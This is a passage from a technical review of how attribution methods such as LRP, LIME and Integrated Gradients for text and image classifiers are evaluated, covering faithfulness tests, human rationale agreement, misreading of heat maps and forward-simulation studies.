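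*ERASER* has examples of both patterns. The next table compares attention weights with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. The first number in each cell is agreement with people (area under the precision-recall curve), and the second is the average drop in the model's probability after removing the method's top tokens.

| | Attention | LIME | Random scores |
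|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.594 / 0.072 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

Removing LIME's top tokens caused the largest drop on all three datasets. LIME also agreed most with the words people marked on e-SNLI, but on the common-sense questions in CoS-E it agreed less than random scores did. Ranking the methods by agreement would therefore put the most faithful method first on e-SNLI but last on CoS-E.

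Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, used GPT-4 in place of human experts to rank the words in a text by how much they contributed to a given label. GPT-4's rankings correlated with those of one language-technology researcher at 0.71 to 0.86. Lu and Ma then compared GPT-4's rankings with the output of six attribution methods on film reviews, voice commands and newsgroup posts, using BERT and a related model, RoBERTa.

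LIME and the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over different combinations of the other words, did best in the faithfulness tests. On the reviews and commands, more than 60% of their top four words were also in GPT-4's top four. Lu and Ma conclude that a method can be both faithful and plausible. But these texts averaged only seven to nine words. Two random choices of four words from a 7.4-word text would overlap by 4/7.4, or 54%, on average, so 60% is not much better than chance. The methods' full word rankings agreed only weakly with GPT-4's.

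GPT-4's results in the faithfulness tests are better evidence that the two properties can coincide. On newsgroup posts, removing the words that GPT-4 ranked highest lowered BERT's probability by 0.58. The drop was 0.89 for the Shapley value and 0.69 for LIME, but only 0.44 for attention weights and 0.22 for Integrated Gradients. Although GPT-4 saw only the text and the label, its rankings were more faithful than some attributions calculated from BERT, presumably because BERT relied on words that obviously belonged to the topic.

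The same result shows the danger of using GPT-4 as the expert. GPT-4's ranking would stay the same if BERT had learned to classify the posts from a shortcut, because nothing in the prompt depends on how BERT works. The check against a researcher shows that GPT-4 can reproduce the researcher's judgement, which makes plausibility easier to measure, but neither of them could see what BERT had used to classify the posts.

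### Attributions trained to match people

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) argues that agreement with human rationales is the "more principled" measure for high-stakes uses, where people must be able to interpret the explanation. Mihaila bases this partly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Deleting words produces unnatural text, and a model that can reach the same answer in several ways may compensate for the loss of an important word. Mihaila adds that faithfulness tests also risk being circular without correct attributions to compare against.

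If the goal is agreement with people's markings, one can train a network for it directly. Mihaila's ExpNet is a small network that predicts whether people would mark each token as important in a text that BERT has classified. BERT collects information for its decision in a special token at the start of the text. Each of the 12 attention heads in BERT's last layer computes how much this special token attends to a given token and how much that token attends back. ExpNet turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the given token is important.

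Mihaila trained ExpNet on human rationales for hate speech (HateXplain), and on rationales written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for film reviews (SST-2) and for sentences with faulty grammar (CoLA). Each run trained ExpNet on two of these tasks and tested it on the third against rationales marked by people. The table compares ExpNet's token F1 with the scores of random choices, LRP and the best of the twelve established methods.

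| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks, but its lead was clearly larger than the margins of error only on HateXplain. On CoLA, all twelve established methods did worse than random choices, but the gap was larger than the margins of error for only two of them. For all twelve, Mihaila kept the top 15 tokens of each sentence. Most CoLA sentences are shorter than that, so the whole sentence may often have been selected, which would explain why all twelve scored between 0.32 and 0.36.

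ExpNet can highlight words on a task for which nobody has collected rationales, and it is fast because it needs no gradients or repeated runs of the model. A moderator checking hundreds of posts for hate speech could use it to find the offensive words quickly. For this use, the highlights should match what a careful reader would mark, and F1 measures that match directly.

A high F1 on new texts shows that ExpNet has learned to predict people's marks, but it can't show that the highlights are faithful, because training didn't measure which words changed BERT's output. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, so the results provide little evidence of how well it explains errors.

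ExpNet's design makes the problem worse. It takes the last layer's attention weights as input, but not the values they multiply or the final step that turns the result into a label. If two versions of BERT differed only in those later parts, so that one relied on "film" and the other on "dull", their attention weights for "The film was dull" would be identical, and so would their ExpNet highlights. The highlights would be wrong for at least one version, but both would get the same F1 against the words the annotators marked.

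The weaknesses of deletion tests are reasons to design better tests of what the model used, but agreement with the words people mark as important still measures something else. This difference matters more in high-stakes uses because, as Sun warns, unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model and hide its failures. Mihaila concedes part of this point in the paper's limitations, which describe ExpNet's outputs as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" rather than ground truth.

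## How people misread highlighted words

Before readers can judge whether "film" deserves a score of 0.4, they have to read that score correctly from the heat map. *See What I Mean?* (2025) breaks the reading of an LRP heat map of a photograph into steps. The viewer notices the most prominent red area, works out what the colour stands for, and only then combines this with knowledge of the model and the data. People can make mistakes in the first two steps even if the attribution is perfectly faithful.

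Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read heat maps over text as intended in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Jacovi and Goldberg, who hold that people cannot judge faithfulness, co-wrote the paper.

### Rating words with random colours

The main study showed readers heat maps of 150 short sentences from English online reviews and presented them as explanations of a sentiment model. Deeper red meant greater importance. For each sentence, the researchers picked one word at random, such as "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don.", and asked readers to rate from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the model. Fifty crowd workers each rated one word in every sentence, which gave 7,500 ratings.

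Schuff and colleagues assigned the colours at random, differently for each worker, instead of taking them from a model. A real attribution for a sentiment model would probably give "amazing" a high score, so a high rating for that word could come from the colour or from the worker's own opinion. Random colours have no connection with a word's length, meaning or position, so if these still affect the ratings, the cause must be how people read the display. Random scores also cover the range from white to deep red evenly. They often make no sense, but Schuff and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning may not either.

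The analysis tests whether words of the same colour get different ratings, since there is no correct rating for, say, a medium red. The statistical model, a generalized additive mixed model, assumes that each worker has a continuous impression of a word's importance and gives a higher rating each time that impression passes a threshold. It treats the impression as a sum of curves, one for each factor, such as colour or word length, with extra terms for pairs of factors. The data determine the shape of each curve, which is flat if the factor does not help to predict the ratings. The model also allows for workers who rate everything high or respond strongly to colour.

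### What changed the ratings besides colour

Colour had by far the strongest influence. Its test statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than its size, was 729. The other significant factors had values between 1.6 and 4.4. The curve for colour also covered a much wider range than any other, so the workers did read the heat maps. But five other factors changed the ratings of words with the same colour:

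- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise. The fall has no clear explanation.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a wider range of shades leaves readers less sure which one counts as the maximum.
- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones.
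- A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were darker. One worker gave "Best" a 2 because its pink was lighter than the reds around it.
- Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences, perhaps because workers at first kept the top of the scale free for more extreme cases.

In "The film was dull", the words "film" and "dull" have the same length, so their coloured areas are equal, but "dull" has a much stronger sentiment. If both had the same shade, readers would tend to rate "dull" higher. If the scores were 0.4 for "film" and 0.2 for "dull", readers would probably still put "film" first because of the colour. If they were 0.32 and 0.30, readers could easily reverse the order. A long text has many pairs of tokens with scores this close.

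### Which effects recurred

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German, again with random colours, but described the model as a fact checker. They collected 3,750 ratings from 25 people. Word length, sentence length and order of presentation again affected the ratings, but the rank of a word's colour did not. Position in the sentence, capital letters and grammatical role also affected them. When the colour was the same, readers rated time expressions such as "today" about one point higher than punctuation marks.

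A third study used real attributions, computed with Integrated Gradients for an English sentiment model. Sixty people gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them on ordinary heat maps and the rest on two alternative displays. On the ordinary heat maps, word length and colour rank again affected the ratings, and word frequency did so for the first time.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same question and scale with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact checker. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP scores, which estimate Shapley values. The table shows which factors had significant effects on ordinary heat maps in all five experiments. A dash means the results include no test of the factor.

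| | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour rank in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
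| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment | Yes | – | No | – | – |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Only colour and word length mattered every time. Jacovi and colleagues also say that the effect of capital letters replicated for SHAP scores, but the p-value in their detailed results is 0.71.

Colour was less dominant with the SHAP scores. Its test statistic was 19, compared with 581 when the colours were random. In the SHAP experiment, the statistics for order of presentation and word length were 6 and 4. That experiment had fewer participants, and its scores did not cover the range evenly, which made an effect of colour harder to detect. Real attributions may often cover the range unevenly.

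### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly asked whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They compared neighbours that form a unit with the rated word, as "New" does with "York", to neighbours that do not. To count as a unit, two words had to belong to the same smallest phrase in the sentence's grammatical structure and occur together unusually often in Wikipedia.

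With random colours, a darker left neighbour in the same unit made a moderately coloured word seem more important, an effect called assimilation. A darker neighbour outside the unit made the word seem less important, which is called contrast. Right neighbours in the same unit had no significant effect. With SHAP scores, only right neighbours in the same unit had a significant effect, which was assimilation for pale words and contrast for moderately coloured ones.

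These effects are small. Their test statistics with random colours were between 0.5 and 1.5, and Jacovi and colleagues don't report the size of the effects in rating points. Two of the three significant results had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049, which would not be significant after correcting for testing four kinds of neighbour. The switch from left to right neighbours is also hard to explain, although Jacovi and colleagues suggest that SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other. The experiments give good reason to think that neighbours can matter, but not enough evidence to predict how a particular heat map will mislead readers.

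### When readers answer for themselves

One worker in the main study commented that they gave a red full stop only a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because there seemed to be no reason for a full stop to be important. Schuff and colleagues call this attribute substitution, a term from psychology for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Here, people partly judge what would matter to them, which is easier than judging what mattered to the model.

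The sentiment effect fits this explanation, since people judging a review would rely on emotional words. But only one of the two experiments that tested sentiment found the effect, so the comments are important evidence too. In the German study, they included many similar cases.

The worker with the full stop arguably did not misread anything. Workers were asked what they thought had mattered to the model, and someone who doubts a heat map can reasonably give it less weight. Such doubts were justified when the colours were random. This reasoning applies to sentiment and punctuation but not to word length, because a word's length gives no reason to doubt its colour. Whether or not the doubt is reasonable, the rating mixes the displayed score with the reader's own opinion. Readers are also likely to discount the tokens on which models and people differ, such as the punctuation marks that can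 influence language models.

A related tendency is belief bias, judging an argument by whether one already believes it rather than by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this valid argument more often than the same argument with cats in place of birds. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, warn that time pressure strengthens the bias and that crowd workers have an incentive to hurry.

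In one study, researchers trained a question-answering model to follow an absurd rule, choosing the first place in a passage where the last word of the question occurs. They then asked people to predict the model's answers and showed them the actual answer each time. Without highlights, people gave the model's answer only 16% of the time and the true answer 48% of the time. They gave the model's answer 69% of the time with highlights from a simple gradient method and 58% with highlights from Integrated Gradients, so heat maps can overcome prior beliefs when people also get feedback. For an ordinary model, whose answers were mostly correct, people predicted better with Integrated Gradients (84%) than with the simple gradient method (79%). Anyone testing only the ordinary model would therefore have chosen Integrated Gradients, which helped less when the model behaved strangely.

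For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a model's predictions. When participants thought a prediction was wrong, they drew on their intuition about which features matter to find reasons to override it. Relying on intuition is sensible for someone deciding whether to take advice, but it biases a rating that is meant to record what the heat map shows.

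Heat maps may have less influence on how people judge the text itself. In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2024), 114 people judged whether sentences were racist or misogynistic, first without word scores and then with them. None of the three ways of presenting the scores significantly changed people's judgements. However, the researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

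### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in their third study. One replaced colour with vertical bars in a separate strip, so that every word had the same space and the top and bottom of the strip marked the ends of the scale. The other kept the heat map but adjusted its colours to cancel the expected distortion.

They corrected the colours by using the statistical model from the first study to predict how important each word would seem in its sentence, and how important the same colour would seem in a neutral reference case. If the word would seem more important than in the reference case, the program made its colour slightly paler, and if less important, slightly darker. It went through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's colour changes the ranks of the others. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", for example, it made "thanks" paler and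 the rest darker.

| | Bar chart | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of word length | Removed | Different, but just as distorting |
| Effect of order of presentation | Remained | Removed |
| Effect of colour rank | Remained | Remained |
| Overall level of ratings | Lower by a third to half a point | Higher by half a point to a point |

The bars corrected the word-length effect as intended, which supports the idea that the size of the coloured area causes it. The result for order of presentation is less impressive, because order had no significant effect on the ordinary heat maps in this study, so there may have been little to correct. Neither remedy removed most of the other distortions. The predictions for the correction procedure had been much better, such as removing 84% of the distortion in "I remain unhappy". Schuff and colleagues suspect that belief-related distortions differ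 between people and would need a separate correction for each reader.

Readers may also dislike the more accurate display. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 research articles each, with attention weights shown as background colour, as the darkness of the text, or as horizontal bars under the words. On systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. They also found the bars more frustrating and more work. The study had very few participants, used different bars from Schuff and colleagues, and measured preference rather than how accurately the experts read the weights. Still, someone choosing a display by such ratings would reject bars, although bars removed the word-length effect in Schuff and colleagues' study.

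### What misreading does to ratings

These experiments do not show that people fail to notice unfaithful scores. Some used random colours, which do not describe any model and so cannot be faithful or unfaithful. The experiments with Integrated Gradients and SHAP used real models, but nobody asked the participants whether the scores were right. As Schuff and colleagues note, people could misread even an entirely faithful attribution.

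Misreading makes ratings of heat maps a worse measure of faithfulness, because people can rate only what they see. Suppose two methods are equally faithful to two different models, but one heat map highlights long, emotional words and the other highlights commas. Readers will tend to overestimate the highlighting on the words and underestimate it on the commas, and may rate the methods differently for that reason alone.

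Workers in the main study also differed greatly in how high they rated words and how strongly they responded to colour. If one small group rates LRP and another rates LIME, a difference in scores may therefore come from the groups. Having the same people rate both methods in random order controls for these differences and for the upward drift over time. It does not remove distortions that all readers share.

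A general liking for an explanation can also affect how people rate each of its qualities, which is known as a halo effect. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare LRP highlights with written explanations of why a product review looked fake. People preferred the written ones on all six qualities measured, including trust, satisfaction and understandability. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and support for decisions at 0.96. Naveed and colleagues see this as a halo effect. Asking about trust and understanding separately therefore added hardly any information.

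The highlights confused people. One participant wanted a short note beside them explaining why the highlighted words were relevant. But the written explanations came from a language model that judged whether a review was fake and gave reasons of the kind shoppers had mentioned in interviews. Its instructions included no LRP scores or other information about how a separate classifier had reached its decision. Naveed and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so the written explanations could have been entirely wrong about such a classifier despite participants' strong preference for them.

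## Whether people can predict or choose between models from attributions

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output, and running the model shows whether they are right. Ratings of heat maps cannot be checked this way. Tests that score people against the model's actual behavior are the strongest form of human evaluation, because a plausible but misleading explanation should lead people to wrong predictions.

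### Scoring people against the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this idea into a measure. They trained one group of people on inputs, outputs and explanations, and another on inputs and outputs alone. Both groups then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. The score of an explanation method, which they call its utility, is a ratio:

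utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

If people predict 60% of the outputs correctly without explanations and 75% with them, the utility is 1.25 (75/60). The score doesn't use the correct labels, so people have to predict the model's mistakes too. The group without explanations is essential because people can often predict a good model's output by giving the right answer. If a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, a careful reader who ignores the model will correctly predict about 90 of its labels.

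People can also predict well from an unfaithful explanation. For example, a program could look up the model's label for the sentence "The acting was superb but the plot was dull" and colour whichever adjective fits it. Any reader could then tell the label from the colour, even if the model relied on neither adjective. Colin and colleagues call this leakage, and they prevented it by hiding the explanations during the test. Highlights can add information to the input, as they do in this example and in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Sun nevertheless leaves them visible during the test, on the grounds that highlighted input words, unlike written explanations, contain no additional information.

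González and colleagues object to hiding the explanations. They argue that no experiment can show people enough examples to learn how a model behaves, unless the task is very easy. People who have not learned this will rely on their own view of the right answer.

### Picking the more accurate classifier

When people choose between two models, their choice is correct if they pick the one with the higher measured accuracy. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested LRP on this task and two others, using Amazon reviews, which are positive or negative, and ArXiv abstracts, which are from computer science, mathematics or physics. Their models were small convolutional networks that detect informative phrases of two to four words.

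For the reviews, the worse classifier was trained for only one pass through the data and had an F1 of 0.81, against 0.90 for the better one. For the abstracts, the worse classifier was trained on one narrow subfield per class, such as quantum physics for physics, and had an F1 of 0.85, against 0.94. Each task used 100 texts from each set, half of them misclassified. The study recruited 367 crowd workers for the reviews, with three answering each question, and 121 graduates and postgraduate students for the abstracts, with one answering each question.

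Each explanation was up to three words or phrases from the text. Besides LRP and LIME, the nine methods included DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP but explains the difference from the output for a blank input. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find influential phrases, and another method fits decision trees that imitate the last layers of the network. Two baselines picked words or phrases at random. Scores run from −1 to 1. People who always answered confidently and were right 62% of the time would score 0.24.

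| | Better classifier, reviews | Better classifier, abstracts | Model's label, reviews | Model's label, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
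| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Decision trees, phrases | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

On the reviews, no method clearly showed which classifier was worse. Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score, 0.07, but it was not significantly better than any other method, including random selections. The three workers who saw the same pair of heat maps agreed on a choice barely more than chance would predict (about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The scores can't show whether the highlights contained no clue to the worse classifier or whether people missed one that was there.

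LRP did somewhat better on the abstracts. With phrases, it scored 0.24 when both classifiers had labelled the text correctly, but −0.01 when both were wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that even a good classifier's evidence for a wrong label is usually unconvincing, so it does not make that classifier look better. People chose by how reasonable the highlights looked, although their answers were scored on which model was more accurate. They also tended to prefer the explanation with more fragments, and some marked down phrases that ran awkwardly across a sentence boundary.

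González and colleagues show that such results depend on which models people compare. They asked 48 crowd workers to choose between two question-answering models from highlighted words. When one was an ordinary BERT model and the other followed an absurd rule, people chose correctly 89% of the time with a simple gradient method and 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients. When the worse model was a smaller version of BERT, about 20 F1 points less accurate, they chose correctly 85% of the time with the simple gradient method but only 52% of the time with Integrated Gradients, which is close to chance. For this second pair, people complained in half of their comments on the Integrated Gradients highlights that the words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients was the more faithful method. If it was, people chose less accurately with the more faithful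 highlights because they could not make sense of them.

### Guessing the label from fragments

In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's second task, people saw the fragments without the rest of the text and guessed the model's label (last two columns of the table). On the abstracts, word-level LRP scored 0.26, below both random phrases at 0.29 and LIME at 0.70.

The comparison between word-level LRP and random phrases is uneven, because three phrases contain six to twelve words in total and word-level LRP supplied only three. LRP beat random selection when both supplied words and when both supplied phrases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing LRP's top words with the words around them.

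LIME's lead is harder to interpret because people who see only the fragments can only judge which label such words usually go with. If a model labels "The film was dull" negative because of "film", people can't infer the label from a faithful explanation, which shows "film", but they guess correctly from an unfaithful one that shows "dull". Guesses are scored against the model's label, but people make them using their knowledge of English, so the scores rank methods by how informative their fragments are to readers.

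For example, a classifier labelled one review of a kitchen utensil positive with a probability of only 0.51. LIME's top three words for "positive" were "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps", and LRP's were "are", "not" and "6". A person shown only LIME's list would guess "positive", but the reviewer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably" and that the utensil was "not what I wanted". LIME's words fit the label better than LRP's when read out of context, but that doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

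LIME's score may still partly reflect faithfulness. LIME selects words whose removal lowers the probability of the label, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this is why its words fit the label so well. On misclassified reviews, people shown LIME's words tended to guess the model's wrong label (0.64), while people shown LRP's words did no better than chance (−0.01). But most reviews contain some words that fit each label, so a method could find suitable ones whether or not the network had used them.

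Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on photographs in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*. They uncovered each picture bit by bit, starting with the parts a method ranked highest, until people recognised the object. LRP, occlusion, a network that compares image parts with learned prototypes, and maps made by people all did about equally well, although they often highlighted very different regions. People can recognise a horse from its head or its legs, so their recognising it does not show which part the classifier used.

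The third task is further removed from the model's behaviour, because it scored people's guesses against the true class of the text. Phrase-level LRP had the highest score on the abstracts (0.17) and nearly the highest on the reviews (0.08), but all nine methods scored below zero on texts the model had misclassified. With LRP, participants sometimes guessed correctly because the evidence looked bad. For one computer science abstract that the model had labelled physics, LRP gave "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The participant recognised these as computer science and confidently gave the right answer.

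These networks have no attention layers, so the disputes about how LRP should treat attention do not apply to them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with CP-LRP or AttnLRP heat maps of a large language model.

### Explanations of known correctness

None of these experiments changed how correct an explanation was while keeping everything else the same. Baer and colleagues did this by inventing the classifier. They generated curves of 200 points each by random walk, inserted a 30-point stretch with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) into each curve, and showed the curves to 200 people. The supposed AI classified every curve by the inserted stretch alone. The random walk produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to find the inserted one.

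Each participant belonged to one of four groups. In the first, the heat map covered exactly the right stretch of the curve. In the others, the researchers had shifted it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Noise and colour strength were the same in every group. The heat map marked a location but not a class, so participants couldn't read the answer directly from it. They first practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's decision after each one. They then predicted its decisions for 20 more curves, with heat maps but without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

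| Correctness of the heat map | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and also lower at 70% than at 85%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, where the researchers could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more (two extra errors in 20). The drop of 0.066 between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a drop of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. Baer and colleagues see a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heat map make no difference to people.

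The averages hide a split among the participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of their predictions right. So less correct heat maps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

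After the test, people described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 51 people shown fully correct heat maps, only 14 named the peaks and valleys, and 12 of those 14 were among the 23 best predictors. Of the other 11 best predictors, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to predict the AI without understanding its rule, or struggled to put the rule into words. Across the four groups, 23 people mentioned only the coloured areas, not the curve beneath them.

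People's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably indicate how well they could predict the AI. Baer and colleagues asked them to rate five statements, such as whether they understood how the AI works. When the explanations were fully correct, these ratings correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, but at lower levels of correctness most correlations were close to zero. At 55% correctness, people predicted little better than chance, yet 37% still agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% at full correctness. An auditor who doesn't know how correct an explanation is therefore cannot tell whether such ratings are informative.

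The study used time series, a simulated classifier and a single rule, which limits how far its results extend to text. Participants had no prior knowledge that could help them, whereas readers of a film review know English. The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct heat map described both the AI and the task correctly. If a model relies on the word "film" to judge a review, a heat map that describes the model correctly will describe the task incorrectly. The errors in the study's heat maps were all sideways shifts, but an LRP heat map may be wrong in other ways, such as swapping the scores of two words. Every group had a heat map, so the study cannot show whether a bad one is worse than none.

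### From prediction accuracy back to correctness

Someone validating an attribution works in the opposite direction from Baer and colleagues, inferring how correct the explanation is from how well people predict the model. The study's results show how much this inference could reveal in its favourable setting.

Suppose an unknown method is equally likely to be 100% or 70% correct, and one person tries it on the curves. If that person gets at least 80% right, this is strong evidence for the fully correct method, because 45% of people managed it at full correctness and nobody did at 70%. If the person gets less than 80% right, the evidence is much weaker. At full correctness 55% of people did that badly, and at 70% everyone did, so the chance that the method is fully correct is

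0.55 / (0.55 + 1) = 35%

which is not far below the 50% it started from.

A larger group gives a more precise result, but about 50 people could still only distinguish the two higher levels of correctness from the two lower ones, not the levels within each pair. This assumes that all four levels are equally likely beforehand and that group averages vary as the standard deviations in the table imply. An average of 0.65 would leave a 62% chance that the heat maps are 85% correct and a 38% chance that they are fully correct, and would practically exclude the two lower levels. An average of 0.53 would leave a 57% chance that they are 55% correct and a 43% chance that they are 70% correct, and would exclude the two higher levels.

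Even this requires the table, which the researchers could make only because they set the heat maps' correctness themselves. On a harder task, people might average 0.53 with perfect heat maps. Nobody has a similar table for LRP on a language model. To make one, researchers would have to determine how correct many LRP heat maps are without relying on human predictions.

Overlap with the right stretch is also a coarser property than the order of two scores. People could find the peak without knowing whether one point should be coloured slightly more strongly than the next. They could also learn that a model relies on "film" and "dull" without learning which word counts for more.

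### When faithfulness scores do not predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues measured the utility of six attribution methods with 1,150 people and three image classifiers. In each of three sessions, people studied five images and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones. The first classifier separated huskies from wolves, but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and wolves and for the foxes, half of the outputs shown were wrong, so recognising the animals did not help people predict the output. A control group saw highlights that did not depend on the classifier.

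| Utility | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Simple gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control highlights | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the dogs. In the last session, people who had trained with it correctly predicted 84.1% of the outputs, against 62.9% for people without explanations. The simple gradient was among the best methods for the leaves but among the worst for the dogs. No method helped with the foxes. Gradient × Input, which amounts to LRP with particular rules, did not significantly help people on any of the three tasks. The study did not include LRP under that name.

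The researchers then compared the methods' usefulness to people with their results on a perturbation test, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels first. Methods that did better on this test were not more useful, and there was weak evidence that they were less useful. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a heat map shows which regions the classifier relied on but not what it detected there. If both foxes have highlighted ears, people do not know which feature of the ears matters. Similarly, a reader who sees strong colour on a word in a text cannot tell whether the model responded to the word's meaning, its position or its part in a grammatical pattern.

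Perturbation tests can also measure faithfulness badly, which may partly explain the mismatch. But if Colin and colleagues' explanation is right, a faithful heat map could be useless for prediction whenever people need to know more than the location it shows. Low utility would then not be evidence that the map is unfaithful.

### Checking BERT's answers with conservative LRP

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested heat maps from CP-LRP, the LRP variant that treats attention weights as constants. A BERT model answered questions about short passages, and 136 people each judged whether eight of its answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw either the 15 highest-scoring words highlighted or some other explanation. The table covers the groups that saw highlights and a group that judged the same answers without any.

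| | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 97 of 120 | 81% |
| No explanation | 95 of 120 | 79% |
| CP-LRP | 87 of 120 | 73% |
| Words highlighted by people | 92 of 128 | 72% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 | 72% |

These differences were not significant. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study, with about 15 people per group, was too small to detect modest effects. It therefore does not show that CP-LRP makes people worse at the task.

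Helpfulness ratings did not match accuracy. People rated words highlighted by other people, and even the highlighted answer alone, as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine heat map. Integrated Gradients had the lowest helpfulness ratings but led to the most correct judgements. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). This is partly because half of the answers were wrong, which gave an advantage to people who doubted the AI. Across all explanation types, people correctly judged 95% of BERT's correct answers but only 52% of its wrong ones.

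The task measures whether people can check an answer. Unlike in forward simulation, their judgements are not scored against BERT's behaviour. One question asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as Khagan, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". CP-LRP highlighted the words "posthumously declared", which come just before that phrase in the passage. If BERT chose its answer because of these words, the heat map was faithful. But it also made the wrong answer look well supported, so it could have made people do worse at the task by leading them to accept that answer.

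Pafla and colleagues admit that before the study they, like everyone else, thought well of a heat map when it highlighted the words they would have chosen and felt frustrated when it did not.

### Predicting language models

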